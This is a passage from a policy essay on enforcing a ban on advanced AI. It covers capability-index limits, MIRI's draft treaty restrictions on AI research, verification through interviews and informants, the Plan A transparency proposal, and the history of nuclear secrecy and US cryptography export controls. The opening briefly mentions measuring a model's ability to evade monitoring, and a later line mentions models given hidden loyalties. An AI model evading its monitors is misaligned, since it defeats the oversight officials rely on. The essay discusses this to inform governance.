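Kaplan would track loss, a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A measure of overall ability would include the effects of reinforcement learning. If a model is good at evading monitors, officials have less reason to trust its other results. The research speedup shows how close a company is to recursive self-improvement, which no test of a single model can show.

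A law could limit overall ability by setting a maximum score on an index such as Epoch's. The limit would apply regardless of the compute or method used to train a model. But the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether Google had broken the law. To be sure of staying under the limit, a developer would have to stop about four points below it. If prosecutors had to show that the whole interval was above the limit, a developer could exceed it by two points with little risk of conviction.

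An index also averages different skills. A model that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at everything else might get a modest score, even though supporters of a ban fear that kind of model most. Its maintainers have to keep adding harder tests, which can change the scores of existing models. If the law adopted each revision automatically, a private research group would be deciding what counted as a crime, but requiring a regulator to approve each revision would make the legal index lag behind the current one.

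A ban could apply to any model that exceeded any one of several capability limits. Developers would find it hard to manipulate every measure at once, but the ban would also catch more harmless models by accident. Those mistakes would be easier to accept if exceeding a limit led to an inspection rather than directly to prosecution.

### Developers who refuse to take part

All these measures work best when companies cooperate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A less cooperative company could give outside evaluators a weaker version of its model or a misleading account of its research. Even Anthropic redacted much of what METR wanted to publish.

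Open-weight models are the exception because outsiders can test them without the developers' help. Ivanov measured their loss this way, leaving out one model only because it did not fit on his machine. Anyone with enough chips can also test what an open model does after further training. These checks come too late to prevent the release, but they could support a prosecution or help governments prepare. Outsiders can't test unreleased models at all, and the checks don't work for released closed models either, since customers can usually use only the finished product and cannot see the base model's loss.

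A law could require known developers to let inspectors test models during training and make refusal a separate offence, much as S. 2938 would punish developers for not joining its programme. Prosecutors would then not have to prove what an untested model could do. The Sanders–Casar penalties for attempts could also help, because internal plans and messages might show what a company was trying to build. Employees who faced prison would have a reason to refuse the work or report it, especially if the law protected those who did.

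None of this helps with a developer whom the authorities have not found. A capability test defines what is illegal for a court, but it does not help anyone discover a violation. The authorities could look for large clusters of chips, as under a compute limit, but a small group with an unusually efficient method would not need a large cluster, and a government that secretly built superintelligence could keep its own inspectors away.

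## Proposals to restrict AI research and its publication

The most direct way to deal with unusually efficient methods is to stop people from developing or sharing them. If governments could do that without unacceptable downsides, the fourth premise of the erosion argument would be false.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI contains a detailed plan for restricting AI research. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for them in this case. Steady algorithmic progress would force governments to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually household computers. A sudden advance like the transformer could make the agreement unsafe with almost no warning. A different approach to AI might need so few chips that limits on them would hardly matter.

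The last reason has the weakest evidence. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist, though it does not show that researchers are close to finding one. If they found one, chip limits would give almost no protection, so a research ban would matter most in this case.

### What the draft would restrict

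The draft's research article covers four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capability or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- ways to train models across scattered sites or otherwise get around the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would classify work in these areas as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. They would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

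The draft's list of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP would support the research ban, because inspectors could check a developer's code for techniques that aren't on the list instead of having to judge which ideas are dangerous. The list would do little to stop people from developing new methods, since most of the innovations Barnett studied took less than 10^22 FLOP. But a law-abiding company would have less reason to look for a method it couldn't use in a larger run.

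The draft is unclear about techniques that improve a model's answers without changing its weights. Its definition of training methods excludes prompting (finding better ways to word a request), but its commentary says the ban should cover algorithms for inference. Anyone with access to a model can try new prompts, so a ban that included prompting would apply to a very large number of people.

### How inspectors would check compliance

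Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and run a secure channel for people who accidentally discover something restricted. International inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and station auditors at former AI developers.

Scher and colleagues think interviewing researchers is feasible because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to do the restricted research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An interviewer who saw three people a day could see about 660 a year, so in a year eight interviewers could see all the company staff and a little over a hundred could see all the conference attendees. The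 cost would be small for a treaty of this importance. The harder problem is that people can lie, and polygraphs are not reliable enough to establish whether they have.

The MIRI draft therefore also relies on informants. It would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests adding financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft does not include payments, partly because governments might see them as bribing citizens to betray their country.

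If intelligence pointed to a secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve the inspection, so either could block a search of its own laboratories. An earlier version of the draft, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would have let a majority of a 15-country council order an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and gives the inspected country no right to refuse, though no member has ever requested such an inspection.

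Scher's paper lists 28 possible measures. One is software that reads a company's code and reports only suspected violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Another is prepublication review, in which researchers submit controlled work to an authority before publishing it. He accepts that some measures are not ready to use. The year before, in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he called verification of the research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan.

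These measures would work best on established companies, which have many employees, keep records and have a lot to lose. A secret government project could choose loyal staff and coach them for interviews. A few academics working on a new approach might need only ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a small effort could escape notice.

### Telling dangerous research from the rest

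Scher's paper deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban. Deciding this may be harder than verifying compliance, because researchers often don't know what a method will be good for.

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and tested it mainly on translation. Under MIRI's rules, an official at the time could reasonably have classified the work as research on a specific application and allowed it.

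Safety research raises a similar problem. In 2022, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that safety researchers had helped to develop. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original model with 175 billion. The technique made models better at following instructions and therefore safer in some ways, but it also let a small model do the work of a much larger one. A strict reading of the draft would ban research like this, while a lenient one would let developers describe much capability research as safety research.

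Ordinary efficiency work is no easier to classify. A faster way to do the same calculation, like several of the innovations Barnett studied, helps a weather model or a medical scanner as much as a chatbot.

The draft's category of controlled research reduces the problem, because officials can watch a doubtful project before deciding whether to ban it. They can also judge a method by its measured effect, such as whether it cuts the compute needed by more than some factor. But someone has to run an experiment to measure that effect, and by then the method exists. A rule that covered everything doubtful would avoid most of these mistakes but would also stop much harmless research. Scher and colleagues expect the restriction will have to be "somewhat broad within AI", but hope it will do negligible damage elsewhere.

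### Policing an idea

Governments can restrict the salaries, experiments, conferences and publication that turn ideas into progress, but they cannot stop people from thinking of better training methods, and a good method may fit on one page. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

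Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. In Cotra's rough formula, if labour and experimental compute both fell to 10%, methods would improve at a tenth of the old speed, so a compute limit would last ten times as long. If labour fell to 10% but people kept their chips, it would last about three times as long.

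A research ban could thus gain more time than any reduction in compute thresholds, even if many people broke it. It would also make the remaining researchers less productive than the formula implies, because they couldn't openly compare results or build on each other's papers. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and an evader who wanted to test an idea at scale would need more chips and would be easier to find.

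Those averages are less reassuring about sudden jumps. If there were a 2% chance each year that someone would find a method efficient enough to defeat the chip limits, the chance would be about 10% over five years and 45% over thirty. A ban that reduced the yearly chance to 0.2% would reduce the thirty-year chance to about 6%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but they matter much more for a halt of decades, which MIRI thinks might be necessary, than for a halt of a few years.

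### When an AI system has the idea

The plan to keep track of a few thousand people assumes that humans do the research. Staff at several leading developers warned in a 2026 statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark, that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of this work by the time a treaty takes effect.

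An automated researcher can't resign or talk to an inspector, and its owner can copy it at will. Inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was asking a model to improve AI training methods. In a monitored data centre they could scan requests, or allow the chips to run only approved models. On a private cluster they would see nothing, although the shortage of chips would limit how many experiments the model could run.

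A model could also find a restricted method while doing something legal. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to cut the cost of training its scan-reading software, and the agent finds a method that works just as well for language models. The hospital's staff may not realise that the method is restricted. The draft's channel for accidental discoveries would help only if someone recognised the discovery and reported it.

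Automation makes enforcement easier in one respect, because monitoring software raises fewer objections than monitoring people. The law professor Peter Salib argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, does not cover a chatbot's output because nobody is communicating anything when the chatbot produces text. TechFreedom disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, arguing that the public has a right to receive such information whoever or whatever produced it. Even if Salib is right, his argument does not apply to an engineer who explains the model's answer to a colleague, because the engineer is communicating.

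### Who would hold the power

A research ban would let officials decide which questions scientists may study. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change which research is restricted if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. A quick decision may be necessary when a dangerous method appears, but it also means that a legal project could become restricted a day after it starts.

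An official could use the same power to favour a national company over a foreign rival, or to suppress research that embarrassed the government. If the reasons for a decision were secret, the people affected would struggle to challenge it. But publishing the reasons would show people trying to evade the ban which methods were worth pursuing.

The reporting channel creates another danger because the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. If a student accidentally discovered a method that made superintelligence cheap to build and reported it, the discovery would go to the two governments best able to use it in secret, and each would know that the other had it. A treaty could instead let a few specialists keep such reports sealed, though both governments would find it hard to trust them.

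Scher and colleagues accept that someone could misuse their system for authoritarian purposes. They think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They also think narrow legal powers, international control and openness would reduce the risk of abuse. Their comparison is reasonable for a reader who expects superintelligence soon, but one who thinks it is distant or impossible would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a doubtful threat.

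As well as setting penalties, governments could offer researchers other work. In 1994, the United States and other countries set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. A similar programme could employ AI researchers on medical or safety projects, which would give them less reason to join a hidden laboratory. It would have to compete with some of the highest salaries in industry.

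### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

Supporters of research restrictions often cite American nuclear secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, and using that fuel for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, inside or outside the government. It stays secret unless officials decide that it is safe to publish.

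In 1979, the government tried to enforce this rule by asking a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The freelance writer Howard Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the article together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons.

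In March, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the article. American courts almost never forbid publication in advance, but he reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war. While the magazine appealed, other people began to repeat Morland's research, and researchers found that the government had left sensitive reports on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos. In September, a local newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

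The order delayed one article by several months. It also drew far more attention to the subject than a small magazine could have, and the government's alarm suggested to readers that Morland had got something right. A ban on publishing AI methods would face the same difficulty whenever outsiders could work out a method from public information.

The case left the law unsettled, because no higher court ruled on it. Scher says that other judges may consider the district court's decision but don't have to follow it, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine a similar classification scheme for AI research and warn that the Constitution places significant constraints on what the government can do. (Later court cases over encryption software add to the uncertainty.)

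Nuclear secrecy as a whole has a better record than the *Progressive* case suggests, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But this is probably due in large part to the difficulty of producing the fuel. Spies helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949, three years after the Act. For other countries, knowing how a bomb works has not made the fuel much easier to get. By contrast, a better training method directly reduces the number of chips a developer needs, so a leaked AI secret also weakens the physical controls on chips.

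The American government developed the atomic bomb in secret, employed most of the experts and controlled the factories, whereas AI researchers built their field in public and work mainly for private companies in several countries. Governments could restrict future discoveries, but the methods behind today's models are already in textbooks.

### What company secrecy achieves

Leading AI companies already withhold many of their methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing competition and safety. Google, by contrast, had published the transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

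This secrecy slows followers, but probably not for long. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model of similar ability and published its training method, which anyone could then use. Once people knew the approach worked, a capable competitor needed about four months to find its own version.

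A company that keeps a method secret can still use it to train better models than its rivals, which gives it a reason to look for more such methods. This secrecy can help a ban, because people outside the leading companies may have to work with older methods, but it also hides new methods from regulators. If a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute and tells nobody, a government may not know to lower its compute threshold for a year or more.

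Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, describes evaluating AI companies with limited access to information. When METR assessed the risk of companies losing control of their models, it had to explain in advance why each piece of information mattered, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the companies' answers. When others saw them, they raised many points that the first group had missed.

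### Publishing everything instead

Under Plan A, a proposal from July 2026, the United States and China would slow AI development together but make almost all of the research public instead of restricting it. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, and would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The nonprofit's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

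Under the project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would do their research in special data centres with American and Chinese monitors. Anyone could buy computing time there, run experiments on unfinished models and read the code. A cap of about one megabyte a second on information leaving the data centres would keep weights and some of the training data secret. At that speed, a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 65 days to leave, while a description of a new training method would take less than a second. The plan acknowledges that nearly all new algorithms would become public immediately.

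They accept this for several reasons. Officials would no longer have to rely on company employees, who have a conflict of interest, to tell them whether a model is safe. Independent researchers could find mistakes in a company's safety argument. A company would struggle to give its model hidden loyalties, and a government that abused its powers would leave evidence. Companies would also have less reason to race for better methods, since rivals would get them at once.

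It is uncertain whether sharing would slow research overall. Suppose five companies each find ten improvements a year, all different. If they keep them secret, each company has ten. If they publish them, each has fifty, so the field would move faster unless the loss of incentive reduced discoveries by more than 80%. Companies often find the same improvements, which lowers that threshold. If the fifty included only twenty different ones, a fall of just over half would slow the field. Plan A doesn't depend on incentives alone, because the two governments would also limit the pace of algorithmic progress directly.

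The main objection is that secret projects could also read all the published research. In one episode of *AI 2040*, researchers come close to building an AI that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. The news spreads around the world, and people debate whether to allow a technology that would undermine existing safety tests. The scenario calls the breakthrough "a huge gift" to any covert project.

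The transparency plan compares three designs that would allow research to continue, and gives very rough guesses at the share of algorithmic progress that would leak from each. All three would let companies send weights to separate data centres that run finished models. Under filtered transparency, the only other things that could leave a secure research site would be edited reports and the researchers themselves, while algorithmic security would let nothing else out. The table shows what the guesses would mean for a secret project that makes no discoveries of its own, assuming every improvement saves the same proportion of compute.

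| Design | Share that leaks | Fall in compute needed after five years, if methods improve threefold a year | The same, if methods improve by a factor of 1.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 40 times | 3.1 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13 times | 2.2 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |

If progress is fast, openness greatly helps a secret project. If governments have slowed progress to a factor of 1.4, a secret project gains only a little more from full openness than from fast research behind almost perfect security. The authors think such security is extremely difficult because a researcher can memorise an algorithm, so they would rather prevent dangerous methods from being discovered.

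How much a secret project could do with leaked methods depends on its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which would leave 1.5% untraced. Even 1.5% of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026 would have the computing power of 30,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than six weeks if they worked efficiently.

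In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. If the covert project had every missing chip and a single open project had all the others, the open project would have about 66 times as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and both projects used equally good methods, the open project would be 3.8 years ahead. The real lead would be smaller, because several open projects would divide the chips and obey limits on how they used them.

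That argument works only while the open projects keep advancing. A ban would stop them, and the secret project would eventually overtake them. Full transparency is therefore a poor addition to a ban unless the ban also stops research into new methods. The transparency plan treats a shutdown like MIRI's as a separate option, in which there would be little new research to publish.

Plan A would also be hard to adopt. Companies would lose valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%.

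### Steering research towards methods that spread poorly

Plan A also suggests influencing which methods people develop. A new network design or a better training algorithm is easy to describe and copy. Other improvements are harder to copy because they depend on huge collections of practice tasks, software closely matched to particular chips, or techniques that help only in very large training runs. Regulators could encourage companies to pursue improvements of this second kind, and to get more of their progress from extra computing power than from new ideas.

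Some evidence suggests that restricting research and its publication could work. In Patel and Han's experiments on small models, better data saved more compute than better recipes did. Copying a trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, out of a Plan A data centre would take 46 days, so a secret project would have trouble getting data that a company had not published. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so such designs help small developers less.

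Steering would do little about an unexpected discovery. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare, and asks why they would become more common under the plan. This answer is fair for a delay ending in 2040 but weaker for a ban that has to last much longer.

Methods that do not spread easily are not necessarily safe. For example, companies use large collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned could give models unintended aims. A regulator who favoured such methods would weaken secret projects but might make legal models harder to control.

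## How governments tried to restrict cryptography

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, is a closer test of the fourth premise than nuclear weapons are, because anyone who understands a method can use it on an ordinary computer, without rare materials. Until the 1970s, most American experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. After academics began to publish in the field, the government spent more than 20 years trying to limit what they could share.

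### Two discoveries of the same method

With older codes, the sender and recipient had to agree on a secret key in advance, so someone had to deliver it safely. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key secret. Decrypting the message requires the second key.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, showed in 1970 that this was possible in theory. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, had thought it so clearly impossible that nobody looked for a way. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone system in which the listener added noise to the line to hide the speaker's voice and, knowing what the noise was, could subtract it. Once Ellis saw that the recipient could take part in the encryption, he worked out the proof in a few minutes.

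There was no practical version until 1973, when Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found one. Malcolm Williamson later found another, in which two people openly agree on two numbers, say 5 and 23. One secretly picks 6, works out 5^6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5^15, which is 19. The first person then calculates 19^6 and the second 8^15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19 but neither secret number. If the numbers have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret ones with ordinary computers.

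GCHQ did not disclose this work until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford had already published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described a method, now called RSA, that was essentially the same as Cocks's. The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material.

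GCHQ's secrecy therefore kept the idea from the public for about six and a half years and the first practical method for a little under three and a half. Rediscovery would probably come sooner in AI, where far more people work on the same problems. DeepSeek, for example, took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. A ban that moved most of those people into other work would lengthen the delay. A single case also can't show how often outsiders rediscover secrets, because the ones they never rediscovered may still be secret.

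### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing such work could violate American arms export regulations, which treated encryption as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

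According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was probably legal, but that the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Two of Hellman's students were due to present their work at a conference in October. The lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a long court case, so Hellman presented the work while the students stood on the stage. The government took no action. It could hardly have suppressed the ideas by then, since 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a report on RSA after *Scientific American* described it.

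In 1978, the Department of Justice told President Carter's science adviser that the arms rules were unconstitutional when applied to private researchers' cryptographic ideas. The rules amounted to a prior restraint, meaning that they stopped speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Officials still demanded licences for some cryptographic publications into the 1990s.

The government also had a stronger power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency objected to the patent application. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978 for an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or way to appeal.

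Carl Nicolai and his partners received another secrecy order, for a voice scrambler that cost about $100. According to Time, the NSA had first offered them research contracts and then consulting work, and they had refused both. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a declassified history in which one NSA official thought it "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar designs were already public. The agency's operations staff wanted the order anyway. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

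Most secrecy orders attracted no such attention. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that the number of orders had stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for 20 years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. But only someone who applies for a patent can receive an order. The committee noted that outside inventors could avoid the risk by giving up ownership and publishing their work. An AI researcher who posts a training method online does the same, and often loses little by it.

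### Voluntary review and control of grants

Inman then sought a law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, to restrict cryptographic research. According to an NSA history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

He turned to persuasion. In 1980, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. The group considered compulsory review of papers but rejected it, partly because members without security clearance couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981, it proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and an author who disagreed could go to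 a five-person committee, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to accept the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get published. The review scheme lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

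This is the most encouraging episode for supporters of prepublication review, since researchers cooperated without any legal threat. Wallerstein warned, however, that the field was unusual. It had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency knew the subject very well. If an authority had to review 20,000 AI papers a year and each took one person a day, it would need about 90 reviewers, which any large government could afford. It would be much harder to find 90 people able to recognise an advance like the transformer, which was introduced in a paper about translation, and AI companies would want to hire the same people.

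The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. It reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, and approved the grant that funded Rivest's work on RSA. According to an internal NSA history, the application's wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". In 1980, the NSA objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that they discuss NSA funding instead. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The NSF funded both men, but Adleman's terms required him to report any results that might need classification and hold them back for up to 60 days.

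Grants give governments less control over AI research than they did over cryptography, because companies fund most of the leading AI research. The RSA grant also shows that a funder can't block a discovery it doesn't foresee.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

By the 1990s, personal computers could run strong encryption. In June 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. The Senate was considering a resolution that the government should be able to read encrypted messages, and Zimmermann explains in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that he wanted the public to have strong encryption before it became illegal.

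PGP soon spread abroad, and the Customs Service spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the arms export rules. He maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving reasons. In *News Release* (1996), his lawyer, Dubois, suggested that they might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional.

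During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's complete source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a $55 book. The State Department had already allowed the export of another book containing encryption code. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) pointed out that readers could scan the pages and that it would be politically difficult to ban the export of a book found in any library. MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt from export controls, received no answer and published it in March 1995. That year Hortmann (1995), a mathematician in Bremen, described rebuilding the program with a scanner and text-recognition software in *new source of PGP sourcecode*. Antonomasia (1997) reports in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* that people in Europe did the same with a later version in 1997, after the company behind PGP had legally exported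 its code in books.

Zimmermann thought the investigation had made PGP more popular by giving it a "forbidden" flavour. But the export rules frightened people within reach of American prosecutors. Zimmermann left one volunteer, Hal Finney, out of the book's acknowledgements because it was not safe to name him. The rules could cause serious trouble for known developers without stopping the software.

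The same loophole would work for AI methods but not for large models. At one character per byte and 3,000 characters per page, the 140-gigabyte model from the first section would fill almost 47 million pages, while a description of how to train it more cheaply might fit in a short paper.

In 1993, the Clinton administration tried to get people to use encryption that it could break. The Clipper chip would encrypt phone calls, while the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, for authorised wiretaps. Few people wanted to buy it, and programs like PGP offered encryption without a government key. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to disable the wiretap feature but keep the encryption. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to check the data that identified its key, so a user could try random data until some passed the check, which took about 65,000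 tries on average. The government abandoned the project within a few years.

Designers of AI chips with built-in limits have to expect similar attacks from owners who have physical possession of the chips and plenty of time. They would have one advantage over the designers of Clipper, because a company that needs thousands of AI chips can't replace them with free software.

### Source code in court

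Daniel Bernstein brought the best-known legal challenge to the export rules. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to export it in any form, including as an academic paper. The department later exempted the paper but not the source code or his English instructions.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to challenge how the rules distinguished dangerous code from harmless code. The rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint and help computers detect errors. Snuffle, which filled less than four printed pages, showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. Officials who restricted AI methods would face the same difficulty if a small addition could turn a permitted method into a banned one.

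In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine, but the majority held that this did not remove the code's constitutional protection. The majority found the licensing system unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to answer to a court. The dissenting judge thought exporting code was more like supplying a tool, since most people want to use encryption software rather than discuss it.

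That opinion stood for less than five months. In September, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's eligible active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the court withdrew the opinion (order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). It is therefore not binding precedent, although people often cite it for making source code protected speech. The government changed the rules before the larger panel could decide the case.

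The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules.

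An American law against publishing AI methods might therefore survive in court, but judges would probably want specific criteria, short deadlines and prompt judicial review. MIRI's draft would let one official restrict a new topic immediately, and the government might want to keep the reasons secret, which would make judicial review difficult. A treaty would not solve the problem, because American courts do not let treaties override the Constitution.

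Weights are probably easier to restrict than methods, because American law may protect them less than the papers and code that spread algorithmic progress. The Bernstein majority stressed that people can read source code, and it did not decide whether the machine-readable version was also protected. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. The 2025 export rule on weights ended before a court could consider this argument.

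### Weak products and a later cost

None of these measures stopped the spread of cryptographic ideas. The government had more success controlling products, because companies that wanted to sell to banks or export their software had to follow its standards and rules.

The NSA's influence began with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 and banks used widely. DES uses a single secret key, which anyone can eventually find by trying every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The NSA tried to persuade IBM, which designed DES, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In 1979, Inman publicly denied that the agency had weakened DES, a denial that Corrigan-Gibbs calls misleading if not incorrect.

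Export rules kept many products even weaker. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape, for example, offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how weak short keys were by spending less than $250,000 to build a machine that could break DES. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long a machine that fast would take to try every key.

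| Key length in bits | Where the length appeared | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Exported software in the 1990s | 12 seconds |
| 48 | The NSA's request for DES | 52 minutes |
| 56 | DES as adopted | 9 days |
| 64 | The length before the NSA's request | 6.5 years |
| 128 | Netscape's domestic browser | 10^20 years |

Some 20 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, many foreign users therefore still had encryption that a well-equipped intelligence agency could break. It is hard to tell how much of this delay the controls caused. Inman recalled that people adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had feared, because there was little demand for it outside governments even when good systems were available. Users also made mistakes that left their messages readable.

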